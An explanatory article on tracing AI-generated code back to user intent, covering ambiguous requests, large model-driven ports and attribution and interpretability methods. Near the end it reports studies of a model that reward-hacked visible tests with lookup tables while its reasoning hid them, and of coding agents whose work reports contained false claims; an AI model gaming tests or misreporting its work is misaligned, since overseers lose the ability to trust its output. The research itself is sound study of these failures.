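# Tracing AI-Generated Code Back to Its Intent, Compared with Code in Domain-Specific Languages

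## What it means to trace a program back to its intent

Tracing a program back to its intent means working out, for each part of the program, what the person who asked for the program wanted and how that led to the part. Engineers who build aircraft and medical devices have kept records of this for decades, since an inspector may want to know why a given line of code exists. The same question now arises for software of every kind, because large language models can generate code from requests in ordinary language. A person can get a working program without reading its code, and there is no human author to ask about it afterwards.

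In *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri (2026) defines the "intent gap" as the distance between what a user means and what a program does, and acknowledges that software engineers have always had to deal with it. Lahiri argues that AI widens this gap because models produce code faster than people can review it, and because that code compiles, reads well and often passes a few tests, which makes its mistakes harder to spot than those in hand-written code.

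### The path from a wish to a running program

Suppose a sales manager types into a coding assistant, "For each region, total the large orders, leaving out refunds." The company has five orders on file.

| Region | Amount | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| North | 1200 | sale |
| North | 1000 | sale |
| North | 1500 | refund |
| South | 2000 | sale |
| South | 400 | sale |

The *intent* is what the manager wants the program to do, including details the manager didn't type. These might be a cut-off for "large" that the sales team has used for years, or a wish to see a region with no large orders listed at zero. The *request* is the sentence the manager typed, which expresses only part of the intent. A *specification* states precisely what the program must do, in a form that a machine can check. For this task, it might require each region's total to equal the sum of its sales above 1000. Many people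 don't write a specification, especially when "vibe coding", the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's term for accepting generated code with little or no review.

The model then writes *source code*, the program text in a language such as Python, directly from the request. A compiler translates the source into *compiled code*, the lower-level instructions that a machine runs. (Python's standard implementation does this too, but its instructions run on a software interpreter, not directly on the processor.) The translation should preserve the program's meaning, a property researchers call semantic preservation. *Behaviour* is what the program does when it runs on actual data.

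A model might answer the manager with this Python function:

```python
def regional_totals(orders):
    totals = {}
    for order in orders:
        if order["kind"] == "sale" and order["amount"] > 1000:
            region = order["region"]
            totals[region] = totals.get(region, 0) + order["amount"]
    return totals
```

On the five orders, it returns 1200 for North and 2000 for South. The test for `"sale"` plainly comes from "leaving out refunds", and the use of `region` comes from "for each region". Nothing in the request specifies the number 1000. A *trace link* is a recorded connection between a piece of a program and the requirement, source line or decision it came from. For `1000`, the link would have to lead to a decision, and the model made that decision unless the manager had mentioned the figure earlier in the conversation. The model also chose `>` over `>=`, which determines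 whether the second North order counts.

The request allows at least three programs, and they disagree about North.

| Reading of the request | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Strictly over 1000, refunds dropped | 1200 | 2000 |
| At least 1000, refunds dropped | 1200 + 1000 = 2200 | 2000 |
| Strictly over 1000, refunds subtracted | 1200 − 1500 = −300 | 2000 |

Someone in accounts could well take "leaving out refunds" to mean a figure net of refunds. Subtracting the 1500 refund from the 1200 sale then gives the odd-looking negative total. South comes to 2000 under every reading, so a manager who checked the program against South alone couldn't tell which reading it follows.

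Shorter requests can be ambiguous too. Lahiri's example is an instruction to remove duplicates from a list of integers. For the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, that could mean keeping one copy of each number, which gives 1, 2, 3, 4, or removing every number that occurs more than once, which gives 1, 3, 4. A human programmer would use knowledge of the job to decide, or ask, while a typical model returns tidy code that keeps one copy of each number.

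### General-purpose and domain-specific languages

Python, like Java and Rust, is a *general-purpose language*, meaning that a programmer can write any kind of program in it. A *domain-specific language*, or DSL, is a small language whose words and rules cover one field. SQL, for example, is a DSL for querying databases. An SQL query specifies the columns to return (as in `SELECT region, SUM(amount)`) and the conditions rows must meet, and the database software works out how to find those rows efficiently.

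In a small pipeline language, invented here for illustration, the manager's program could look like this:

```
from orders
filter kind == "sale"
filter amount > 1000
group region: sum amount
```

Each line of the pipeline takes the table from the line above and outputs a modified table. Nearly everything in the pipeline matches part of the request. "Leaving out refunds" is the second line, "large" is the third, and "for each region, total" is the fourth. The Python function needs a loop, a dictionary and a running total, none of which match anything in the request.

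An article on the software news site InfoQ, from when ChatGPT 3.5 was current, bases its case for DSLs on this closeness. It argues that if a model generates code in a language made for tax rules or health questionnaires, a tax consultant or a clinician can check the code by looking at it, without a programmer's help. The argument relies on the author's experience of building such languages and on a small demonstrator, so the claim that these experts can check the code needs better evidence.

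The advantage is also modest for a program this short, because a Python programmer using a data-analysis library such as pandas could write something almost as close to the request. `amount > 1000` in the pipeline reveals no more about where the 1000 came from than the same test does in Python. A DSL can bring the source code closer to the request without making the request reflect the intent any better. Lahiri counts a DSL program as a complete specification from which a tool can generate correct code automatically, but "correct" there means that the code matches the DSL program, even if that program contains the wrong threshold.

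### What "explain this code" can mean

Someone who asks for an explanation of the manager's program may want to know what it does. They can find out from the code and its runs. For example, North's total is 1200 because only one North order is both a sale and larger than 1000. Anyone who can read the program or step through it with a debugger can check this explanation, which would be the same if a person had written the code.

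Tracing a program back to its intent can also mean asking why the generator produced this code and not some other. The answer depends on the model, its training, and the text in its context when it generated `>`. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness, Security, Privacy, Explainability, Efficiency, and Usability of Large Language Models*, reviewed 146 studies of language models for code and found that different explanation techniques gave inconsistent explanations. They also found that researchers had paid more attention to models that classify code, for instance as defective or sound, than to models that write it.

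The manager probably wants to know whether the program is the one they had in mind. Inspecting the code or the model isn't enough to settle this, because only the manager knows what they intended. Lahiri makes this point about specifications, for which there is "no oracle" other than the user, and it holds for programs too.

Automatic tests do not solve this problem. The InfoQ article makes the usual engineering distinction between verifying a program, which means checking it against a stated requirement, and validating it, which means checking that the requirement was the right one. Suppose a tool generates tests by running the manager's program and recording the results. It will record 1200 for North, and the program will pass that test even if the manager meant something else. A model that writes both the program and its tests can build the same misreading into both.

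In practice, one of these kinds of explanation can be satisfactory when another is not. The manager could know exactly how the program arrives at 1200 and still have the wrong program. A model could also choose the intended threshold by luck. The program would then be right, but how it was produced would give no reason to trust the next one. An explanation is *faithful* if it matches what actually produced the code or what the code does, and a fluent defence of `> 1000` might match neither.

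### Programs too large to read

A colleague can sort all this out in a few minutes when the program is seven lines of Python. Two rewrites from 2026 illustrate how far generated code has grown beyond the size where that works.

Bun, a popular toolkit for running JavaScript programs, was originally written mostly in a language called Zig. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Claude, Anthropic's language model, ported it to Rust. The Zig code was 535,496 lines long, excluding comments. The port took 11 days and was supervised by one engineer. At the busiest times, about 64 copies of Claude worked at once and wrote some 1,300 lines a minute. Sumner created Bun and now works for Anthropic, which owns it. He read a lot of the new code side by side with the old, and other copies of Claude reviewed every line. But the change added more than a million lines, so confidence in it had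 to come mainly from Bun's existing tests. Those tests are in TypeScript, so they run unchanged whether Bun is in Zig or Rust, and they make over a million checks on each of Linux, macOS and Windows.

The Rust version passed them all but still had 19 known regressions, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but means something different. In one place, the Zig program performed a necessary step inside an assertion, a check that programmers add to catch mistakes. Claude copied this into Rust using a form of assertion that the compiler removes from release builds, so release builds skipped the step. Debug builds worked, but live page reloading broke for some users. A reader comparing the two programs would have had to know both languages well to notice the error.

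Another regression occurred even though the code had a trace link to its intent. Bun stores long file names in blocks, and the port fixed the block size at 64, where the original had computed a much larger number. The trace link was a plain-English comment above the constant, describing it as a placeholder until a later phase of the port. Nobody replaced it in time, so the maximum number of stored names fell from 8.4 million to 270,272, and real projects ran into the limit.

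GitHub also rewrote the software that runs its Copilot coding agent. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that the company moved it from TypeScript to more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about three and a half months, at a cost of around $120,000 in model usage. One engineer, Stephen Toub, led most of the work with a team's support and estimated that it would once have taken a whole team a year or two. *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026) presents it as a rewrite that the company could not have afforded before agents. Coding agents wrote most of the Rust and teammates reviewed the work, but *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (Jovanović, 2026) points out that no human read all 800,000 lines. At an assumed 500 lines an hour, one person reading full time would need about forty weeks, well over twice as long as the port took.

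Both projects were ports, so their output could be checked against an old program, which most generated code lacks. When both versions are given the same input, any difference in the output is worth investigating. Engineer's Codex says that the existing application "acts as a specification", but cautions that agents miss its hidden behaviour. The old program is also evidence of what the software did, which is not necessarily what people wanted. In the Bun port, Claude carried over at least one indexing error from the Zig version. The first Rust release also fixes 128 bugs present in the last Zig release, and in those cases matching the old behaviour exactly would have been a failure.

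The sales manager has no old program to compare against. If a spreadsheet from last year gave 1200 for North on these orders, a single comparison would rule out two of the three readings. Without one, the only sources for the intent are the request and the manager, who may not have thought about orders of exactly 1000 until someone asks.

### What an auditor needs

An auditor, here meaning anyone who must answer for a program they didn't write, usually gets involved late. For the regional totals, an auditor would want to know what rule the program applies, where that rule came from, who accepted it, and whether the version in use came from the source code on the screen.

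The InfoQ article gives the example of a citizen who receives a tax bill for 15,323 euros, thinks it too high and asks why. If a conventional program calculated the bill, an official can explain the amount by looking up the intermediate values and the branches the calculation took. If the program also has a sensible structure, the official can trace each branch to the passage of law that explains the rule.

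Tax software is easier to trace back to its intent because the law is written down before anyone programs it. Much other software has no equivalent document. Storey (2026), in *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt*, says a system has "intent debt" when the goals, constraints and reasons that should guide it are not written anywhere that people or AI agents could consult. Storey saw this in a student team whose project stalled in week eight of a course, with simple changes breaking things in unexpected places. None of the students could explain why they had made certain design decisions, and they had not recorded the reasons. This was a deeper problem than the messy code they blamed.

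Source code used to make up for some of this, because programmers left traces of their intent in the names they chose and the way they divided up the work. Storey is concerned that with generated code, people may have to record their intent deliberately. A well-chosen name in generated code may reflect a purpose the model inferred rather than the actual one. Storey advises recording intent when a decision is made, since recovering it later is difficult and sometimes impossible. If the sales manager had a cut-off of 1000 in mind, told nobody and has since left the company, analysing `amount > 1000` will not show whether the figure was theirs.

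One remedy is to keep the links as part of the product. *Cognitive Tours* (Storey, 2026) presents a prototype in which a team builds guided paths through a system, connecting user needs to design decisions, code, tests and open questions. AI tools suggest stops on the path and flag those that may be out of date, while people decide what matters and verify the connections. Storey demonstrates the prototype on its own code. In a system the size of GitHub's, verifying the connections would be a large job, and it would fall to the same people who did not have time to read the code.

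## What can be traced inside the language model that wrote the code

If nobody kept trace links during a program's development, the model that generated the code is an obvious place to look for them. Whoever runs the model can inspect its weights (the billions of numbers set during training) and every intermediate calculation. Researchers have used both to estimate which words of a request influenced the code and to predict whether the code is wrong.

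### One token at a time

A language model writes code in tokens, short pieces of text such as `order` or `>`. At each step it takes the request and the code so far, and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software running the model picks one token, appends it and repeats the calculation. Tambon, Chenouard and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Coverage Adequacy*, write the probability of a whole generated text as a product over these steps:

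$$P(T \mid R)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(t_i\mid t_1,\ldots,t_{i-1},R)$$

Here *R* is the request, *T* is the generated text and *t<sub>i</sub>* is its *i*-th token. Suppose the model has written the sales manager's function as far as `order["amount"]`, and gives `>` a probability of 0.6 and `>=` 0.3 (invented figures). Software that always takes the most likely token will write `>` every time. Software that draws tokens at random according to their probabilities will write `>=` in about three runs out of ten. If 1000 follows, North's total in those runs will be 2200 instead of 1200.

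A compiler's derivation, the sequence of rules it applied, connects each instruction in its output to something in its input. In the product above, by contrast, every factor depends on the whole request and all the earlier code, and none is a rule that turns "leaving out refunds" into a test on `kind`. An engineer who saved all the probabilities could see that `>=` was the second most likely choice, but not why `>` was more likely.

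The log also would not separate the choices that matter from those that don't. `amount > 1000` and `1000 < amount` are the same test. `kind == "sale"` and `kind != "refund"` give the same results on the manager's five orders, but would give different results if the company started recording exchanges as well. `>` and `>=` already give different results on the five orders. The log would show each pair only as alternatives with probabilities, whereas whether two programs are equivalent depends on what they do when they run. A model that writes out its reasoning before the code may discuss some alternatives there, but that discussion is also generated text and may not match what produced the code.

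### The same tasks, different code

The choices that nobody records add up to a lot of the program. Huang, Mahmud and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Functional Correctness*, ran three standard code-analysis tools on 65,663 Python programs that 73 models had written for LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of competitive-programming problems. They analysed the programs that passed the benchmark's tests separately, since a failed program may be short only because part of it is missing. These are averages per passing program for four of the models:

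| Model | Lines of code, easy tasks | Comment lines, easy tasks | Lines of code, hard tasks | Comment lines, hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (Thinking) | 9.9 | 2.8 | 27.3 | 6.4 |
| o3 (High) | 12.3 | 3.6 | 35.9 | 11.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.6 | 11.9 | 38.7 | 17.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 12.8 | 0.02 | 42.1 | 0.03 |

The hard-task columns are difficult to compare because each model solved a different set of hard problems, and a model that solves only the simpler ones will have shorter programs. This matters much less on the easy tasks, where excluding failed programs barely changes the average lengths. On those tasks, Gemini wrote nearly one comment line for every line of code, and DeepSeek wrote about one for every 800. Passing programs by OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B had 83 to 95 warnings per 100 lines from the analysis tool Pylint, depending on difficulty, while o3's had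 fewer than one.

The problem statements don't account for differences like these, so the differences must come largely from the models' training and settings. Anyone tracing a generated program line by line will therefore find many features that come from the model rather than from any requirement.

### Measuring influence with gradients

The words of the request affect the probabilities, and that effect can be measured. An attribution is an estimate of how much each part of a model's input influenced its output. One way to get this estimate is to calculate how much the output would change if the input changed slightly.

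Before doing anything else with an input token, a model converts it into an embedding, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers. Calculus gives the rate at which the model's score for an output token changes as each of those numbers changes. Together these rates form the gradient, and the gradient's magnitude is a single number for that pair of tokens:

$$g_{ij}=\left\lVert \frac{\partial y_j}{\partial e_i}\right\rVert$$

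where *e<sub>i</sub>* is the embedding of input token *i* and *y<sub>j</sub>* is the score for output token *j*.

North, Atapour-Abarghouei and Bencomo used these magnitudes in *Code Gradients* to guess which requirement a generated program fails to meet. Their method has five steps.

1. Split the request into segments, one for each requirement. (They did this by hand.)
2. Have the model write the program, and compute the gradient magnitude for every pair of input and output tokens. A request of *n* tokens and a program of *m* tokens give *n* × *m* numbers.
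3. For each input token, keep only its largest magnitude over all the output tokens.
4. Pool the numbers within each segment, by taking either their average or their maximum. Each of these also has a variant that first discards extreme values, because commas and line breaks sometimes scored very high.
5. Take the segment with the lowest pooled value as the one the model "ignored", and ask the model to rewrite the program with close attention to it.

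With maximum pooling, the score of a requirement *S* is the largest magnitude anywhere in its rows of the table:

$$\text{score}(S)=\max_{i\in S}\ \max_{j}\ g_{ij}$$

In their worked example, a developer asks the model CodeLlama for a function that generates a six-character string with at least one number and a repeated character. The generated code checks for the repeated character but not for a number. The number requirement has the lowest pooled gradient, and when the developer points to that requirement in a follow-up message, CodeLlama adds the missing check.

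Even when this works, it does not produce a trace link. Step 3 reduces the full *n* × *m* table to one score per requirement for the whole program, which discards information that might have shown which line of code each requirement influenced most.

North and colleagues tested the method on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems with tests, using four models that are small by current standards. As a baseline, they picked a requirement at random and asked for the same kind of rewrite. The table gives the percentage of problems solved at the first attempt, then the change in percentage points after the rewrite for maximum pooling and for the random choice. They judged maximum pooling the strongest of the four rules.

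| Model | First attempt | All programs rewritten: gradients | All programs rewritten: random | Only failing programs rewritten: gradients | Only failing programs rewritten: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WizardCoder 1B | 3.0 | +2.5 | +2.5 | +4.9 | +4.9 |
| WizardCoder 3B | 13.4 | +2.5 | +0.6 | +4.3 | +4.3 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 42.7 | +1.2 | −3.1 | +4.3 | +4.9 |
| CodeLlama 13B | 43.3 | +0.6 | 0.0 | +2.4 | 0.0 |

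One problem out of 164 is 0.6 points, so the gain of 1.2 points for CodeLlama 7B is two problems, and the gap between +4.3 and +4.9 is one. The largest advantage of gradients over a random requirement was seven problems, also for CodeLlama 7B, when the model rewrote every program. Gradients did better there because they broke fewer working programs. Rewriting with gradients repaired five programs and broke three, while rewriting with a random requirement repaired eight and broke thirteen.

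If a low gradient identified the unmet requirement, the advantage should be clearest among the failing programs, since those are the ones with an unmet requirement. Three of the four models show no advantage there. The exception is CodeLlama 13B, but its advantage may be an error in the paper, which lists four repairs for the random choice. Four repairs would make the last figure in the table +2.4, the same as for gradients. North and colleagues are cautious about these results, and they did not directly check how often the lowest-scoring requirement was the unmet one. The experiment leaves open whether gradients can find missed requirements at all.

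Computing a gradient also requires access to the model's weights, so a company that uses a commercial model through its provider's interface cannot do it. The sales manager's coding assistant is probably such a model, in which case only the provider could run this analysis.

### Measuring influence by leaving parts out

An outsider can still change the request and see what comes back. Vitale, Nguyen-Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks*, do this with a tool called FeatureSHAP, which works on any model that accepts a prompt. It uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing the proceeds of a joint project among its members. The members here are parts of the request. Each part's share is the difference it makes when added to the others, averaged over every order in which the parts could be added:

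$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

*F* is the set of all parts, *S* is a subset of *F* that leaves out part *i*, and *v*(*S*) measures how close the model comes to its original output when the request contains only *S*.

FeatureSHAP first has a language model split the request into meaningful pieces, and checks that the pieces combine to give exactly the original text. It then deletes various combinations of pieces, runs the model on each shortened request and compares the new code with the original code using CodeBLEU, a score that combines overlap in wording, grammatical structure and the way data moves between variables. Eight pieces have a manageable 2<sup>8</sup> = 256 combinations, while 200 separate tokens would have 2<sup>200</sup>. For longer requests, FeatureSHAP can try a random sample of the combinations.

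The manager's request can be split into two pieces, "For each region, total the large orders" and "leaving out refunds". In this example, which uses invented scores, the code generated from the first piece alone has a similarity of 0.8 to the original code. The similarity is 0.1 with only the second piece, 1 with both and 0 with neither. The refund piece raises the similarity by 0.1 when added to nothing and by 0.2 when added to the first piece, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.15. The first piece's Shapley value is 0.85.

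The scores measure influence on the text of the code, and the refund instruction, with a share of 0.15, accounts for only half of one condition. But without that half, the program would add North's 1500 refund to its sales and report 2700 instead of 1200. Vitale and colleagues acknowledge that CodeBLEU may not fully capture whether two programs behave alike.

The researchers tested whether FeatureSHAP's scores are faithful by inserting irrelevant sentences into programming tasks from the BigCodeBench benchmark, such as "Zebras navigate labyrinthine caves using sonar echoes that humans cannot perceive". They kept only the cases in which the model's output stayed exactly the same, so a faithful score for the inserted sentence would be near zero. Across four models, its average score was between 0.010 and 0.029, compared with 0.161 to 0.180 when scores were assigned at random. In a harder version,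 the inserted sentence came from another programming task. FeatureSHAP gave it 0.009 to 0.025 on average, and GPT-5-mini, which estimated the scores just by reading the request and the code, gave it 0.014 to 0.028.

The test is easier to pass than it looks, because it keeps only the cases where removing the sentence from the full request leaves the output unchanged. The effect of that removal is one of the terms in the Shapley average, so that term is zero in every case, and a method based on removal is very unlikely to do badly. The test also covers only sentences that should score low. Vitale and colleagues say that passing it is necessary but not sufficient, and they have no comparable test of whether the high scores are right.

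The discarded cases also show that text unrelated to the user's intent can affect the generated code. Of BigCodeBench's 1,140 tasks, the researchers set aside about 13% for having too many pieces, and no model had more than 395 cases left at the end. For most requests, then, adding a nonsensical sentence changed the code at least slightly.

Vitale and colleagues also asked 37 people, most of them graduate students, to rate six explanations. The median rating was 4 out of 5 for both faithfulness and usefulness. The faithfulness ratings are weak evidence, because participants could judge whether the highlighted words looked important but couldn't see what the model did. One participant worried about accepting code that handled the highlighted parts well while overlooking the rest. Another wanted each piece of the request linked to the code it affected, which FeatureSHAP does not do.

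### Grouping scores by syntax or concept

Some methods attach scores to units that programmers recognise. Compilers and other tools represent a program as a syntax tree, in which a loop is one node and the statements inside it are nodes below. *PROTOCODE* (Bodla and Yang, 2025) describes an earlier method, ASTrust, that combines the model's probabilities for individual tokens into a confidence score for each node. *PROTOCODE* itself uses gradients to estimate how strongly worked examples in the prompt influenced each token, and passes those scores up the tree. A user can then see which parts of the code, such as loops or data structures, the examples affected most. This connects regions of code to the examples in the prompt, but not to the requirements.

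*Enabling Global, Human-Centered Explanations for LLMs* (Khati, Rodriguez-Cardenas et al., 2026) presents CodeQ, a tool that searches for a small set of earlier tokens that is enough to produce the next one. CodeQ starts with no context and repeatedly adds the token that most raises the probability of the model's actual choice. It then sorts the selected tokens into categories such as conditionals, loops and indentation, and totals them over thousands of predictions. A small Python model relied on indentation and punctuation far more often than on program logic. The tokens selected for this model hardly overlapped with those that 37 human participants chose as reasons, scoring 0.074 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement.

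That model has 110 million parameters, far fewer than a current coding assistant, so its reliance on indentation may not carry over to larger models. Khati and colleagues also had to retrain it to handle incomplete contexts before CodeQ could analyse it, so the explanations are of the retrained model rather than the original.

### Features inside the model

A model turns a request into the next token by computing a long list of numbers, called activations, at each of its layers. To find out what information the activations contain, researchers train probes, which are simple classifiers that predict some property from them. They also use sparse autoencoders, separate networks that convert the activations into a much longer list in which only a few entries are active at once. Researchers hope that each entry, called a feature, stands for one recognisable thing.

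In *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?*, Vasson, Ognev and colleagues (2026) looked inside language models for information about the roles that variables play in code. In the manager's function, `totals` is a "gatherer" in the classification they use, because it builds up a result from individual amounts. Probes on five models of up to 12 billion parameters distinguished variables with a given role from similar variables without it, scoring 0.90 on average, where 0.50 is chance level. The best single autoencoder features averaged 0.72. After the team edited code so that a variable lost its role, the probes scored the original higher than the edited version 81 to 88% of the time. But in yes-or-no classification, they still assigned the old role to about 70% of the edited variables.

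A model may not use the information that a probe can read from it. To test this, Vasson and colleagues altered activations while models were writing code. The alterations often changed the roles in the program but made the code less likely to be correct. When they counted only role changes in programs that passed their tests, altering activations along the chosen directions had no clear overall advantage over using random ones. Even if a model perfectly represents `totals` as a gatherer, its code could still gather the wrong values, such as sales net of refunds.

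Other researchers look for signs of correctness. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, Tahimic and Cheng (2025) gave 1,000 basic Python problems to Gemma 2, a Google model with two billion parameters. They recorded its activations at the last token of the prompt, before it had written any code, and searched for features that differed between problems it went on to solve and problems it failed. The feature that best predicted errors flagged 98.5% of the problems the model failed, and 70.3% of the problems it flagged were real failures. Together, these two rates give an F1 score of 0.821.

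Tahimic and Cheng call this reliable and suggest using the feature to flag code for review. But the model solved only 29.9% of the problems, so flagging all of its code would catch every failure and be right 70.1% of the time. That gives an F1 score of about 0.82, which the feature barely improves on.

They also tried to improve the code by strengthening a different feature, one associated with correct programs. This fixed 4.04% of the wrong programs and broke 14.66% of the right ones. At the model's pass rate, that is about 28 programs fixed and 44 broken out of every 1,000.

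*CodeCircuit* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to explaining individual lines. It uses an instruction-tuned version of the same small Gemma model and builds an attribution graph for each line of code the model wrote. To build these graphs, it replaces parts of the network with approximations made of separate features. The nodes of each graph are the active features, the input tokens, the possible outputs, and error terms for whatever the approximation misses. Each connection is weighted by how much one node contributed to another. *CodeCircuit* then reduces each graph to statistics, such as how many features were active and how densely they were connected, and trains a classifier to predict from these whether the line was wrong.

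The classifier's AUROC was 79.9% for Python, 72.2% for C++ and 68.1% for Java. AUROC is the chance that the classifier ranks a random wrong line as more suspicious than a random right one, so guessing gets 50%. Methods based on the model's own confidence scored between 43% and 58%. The classifier does better than guessing, but it is a weak basis for accepting code, because catching 95% of the wrong Python lines would mean also flagging 78% of the right ones. The labels came from another model, GPT-4o, rather than from running the programs, so some lines labeled wrong may be right.

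He and colleagues describe the signal as general across languages, but their results offer little support for this. A classifier trained on C++ scored 53.2% on Python, and the best transfer, from Python to Java, reached 62.2%.

They also report one repair in detail. Gemma had written a binary search, which repeatedly halves a sorted list, with the line `high = mid`. That line can make the search loop forever. Using the graph, the team identified a feature that they interpreted as a shortcut for greedy matching. When they switched it off, the model wrote `high = mid - 1`, which is correct. This is better evidence of cause than a correlation, but it is a single selected case, and they don't report how often such repairs fail.

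The graphs start from the tokens of the prompt, so someone could in principle follow their connections from a line of code back to words in the request. He and colleagues instead use them to predict errors. A warning that `amount > 1000` looks suspicious would not show the manager which requirement the condition violates.

### From influence to correctness

North and colleagues compare their method to watching a programmer who reads only the first of two pages of requirements. An observer would doubt that the code meets the requirements on the second page. Similarly, if a requirement didn't influence the model's code, there is reason to doubt that the code meets it. But a requirement can influence the code without being met, just as a programmer can read a requirement carefully and misunderstand it.

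The manager's refunds are an example of this. One program drops them and another subtracts them. Deleting the phrase "leaving out refunds" would change either program, so an attribution method could give it a high score in both cases, though at most one program does what the manager meant. A requirement can also have too much influence. In one of the HumanEval problems, one of the four models had correctly added up certain numbers among the first *k* elements of a list. When asked to pay closer attention to "the first k elements", it started the running total at the sum of those elements instead of zero, which broke the program.

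Low influence is also ambiguous because, as Vitale and colleagues point out, it can mean either that the model missed the requirement or that it would have met it anyway. If the manager had added "return an empty result when there are no orders", the Python function would have needed no change, because `totals` starts out empty. The new sentence would have scored close to zero even though the program satisfied it.

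Tracing is also difficult when a program omits a requirement entirely, because there is no line of code to trace back. Tambon and colleagues describe a function that should average the whole numbers from `n` to `m`, round the result and convert it to binary, but return −1 if `n` is greater than `m`. A faulty version omits the −1 rule. Two ordinary tests run every line of it and pass, so test coverage, as usually measured, is 100%.

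Tambon and colleagues address this by using influence to choose tests. Attention is the mechanism by which a model weighs other tokens as it processes each one. A model computes it many times in every layer, so individual weights are unreliable for explaining which requirement a test is about. Tambon and colleagues therefore ask a model whether a test follows from the request, artificially increase its attention to one requirement, and check whether its confidence in a yes answer rises. If it does, they count the test as covering that requirement. In the averaging example, only a test with `n` greater than `m` covers the last rule. On such a test, the faulty function returns binary zero instead of −1.

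On two benchmarks, tests chosen this way exposed 49% and 57% of the faults, compared with 18% and 24% for tests chosen by code coverage. The link from requirement to test is still a model's estimate, and recomputing it requires access to the model's internals, but the result of running the test doesn't depend on that estimate. For the manager's program, the method might well show that no test includes a refund. Someone would then have to write that test and decide whether the right total for North is 1200 or −300.

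## Written justifications, recovered trace links and session records

Even without access to the model's weights, the sales manager's company can ask the model to justify the code, have a model match the code to existing documents, or record the session that produced the code. The first two options produce more generated text that someone has to check, while ordinary software can record the session.

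### Asking the model for a justification

Xu, Feng and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that a coding system should deliver a justification with every program. They compare such a system to a compiler that takes requests as its input. Programmers test a compiler's output, and someone has to check generated code too, but many people who now ask for programs can't read them.

They set two criteria for a good justification. *Cognitive alignment* means it is written in natural language and follows the way people reason, so a non-expert can judge the system's decisions without reading code. *Semantic faithfulness* means it accurately reflects the system's internal process and a tool can automatically check it against the code.

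The second criterion has two parts, and an explanation can meet one without meeting the other. Suppose the model tells the manager, "The function keeps only orders above 1000, because you asked for large ones." A tool could confirm the first half against the code, but the sentence doesn't explain why the model chose 1000 rather than 500 or 5000.

Xu and colleagues find existing techniques inadequate. Static analysers, which examine code without running it, can spot faulty patterns but can hardly express what a program is for. Formal verification can express more, but experts must write the specifications. The proposed "neuro-symbolic" alternative combines a neural network with the explicit rules that define a programming language.

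Their example is a server that lets users upload profile pictures and should accept only .png files. During training, the model receives a reward if its justification explicitly discusses that restriction. It receives another for giving consistent justifications of two programs that behave alike, such as one that doesn't check the file type and one that only logs a warning. Once the model is in use, a checker examines each justification in three steps.

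1. Attribution methods link each element of the justification to a part of the code, such as a condition.
2. The checker writes the model's reasoning as rules about those parts, for instance "the code has an `if` on the file type, so the upload is safe".
3. It compares the rules with the formal meaning of the code. If the program saves the file even when the test fails, the justification is unfaithful.

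This is a proposal, with no working system or experiment to support it. The first step depends on attribution, which is still poor at connecting requirements to lines of code. The first reward also gives credit for mentioning the .png rule, which a model could learn to do whether or not its code enforces the rule.

### Whether the stated reasoning matches the code

Small models' reasoning mentions checks that their code omits. In *Décalage*, Mahmud, Tasnim and colleagues (2026) had four models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters write C++ functions from 166 sections of requirements documents, with a few steps of reasoning before each function. Adding an instruction to write secure code raised the share of steps about security from 7.1% to 18.1%. The code changed less. Among functions whose reasoning mentioned a check, the share containing no check that the researchers' pattern-matching recognised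 fell from 66.5% to 50.1%. In one case, the model reasoned about parsing a web page, validating it and scanning it for harmful content, but wrote a function containing only comments and `return true`.

The pattern-matching can miss unusual checks and accept checks unrelated to the reasoning. These models are also much weaker than current coding assistants.

Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, tested twelve open reasoning models, the largest with about 120 billion parameters, on 7,186 problems, of which 861 were coding tasks. They planted a plausible but flawed argument at the start of the model's reasoning and let the model continue from there. A model counts as faithful on a problem if it meets three conditions:

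$$RF(o,o')=\mathbb{1}\left[\chi(o)=1\ \wedge\ \chi(o')=1\ \wedge\ \kappa(o,o')=1\right]$$

Here *o* is the model's normal output and *o′* is its output after the planted argument. χ is 1 if the reasoning and the answer take the same position, or if the output openly explains the change of position. κ is 1 if the planted argument changed the position of the reasoning or the answer. A model fails on χ if its reasoning concludes "at least 1000" and its code then uses `> 1000` without comment. It fails on κ if it would write the same code after any reasoning.

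By this test, 49.7% of outputs were unfaithful, with failures concentrated in mathematics and code. Accuracy did not predict faithfulness once the researchers controlled for the model and the task. For code, they determined the answer's position by whether the program passed its public tests. A model that reasons faithfully towards a correct solution and then makes a mistake may therefore count as unfaithful, so ordinary bugs could account for part of the result. Commercial models are harder to test this way because many providers prevent outsiders from editing the reasoning.

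*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) has a clearer case of reasoning that conceals where code came from. The experiments trained Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, by rewarding it for programs that passed visible tests. The model learned to write lookup tables, which store the expected answers instead of computing them, and many of its programs failed hidden tests. After ordinary training, its reasoning often contained only generic remarks about debugging and left out the table. Modified training methods made the model mention the table in its reasoning more often, but did not necessarily stop it from using one. A lookup-table version of the manager's program would return 1200 and 2000 for the five orders on file but would be useless for new orders.

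### Reports on finished work

A coding agent edits files and runs commands by itself, then reports what it did. For many developers, that report is the main explanation they read. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) checked 435 reports from SWE-chat, a public collection of real sessions between developers and agents, and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them (37%).

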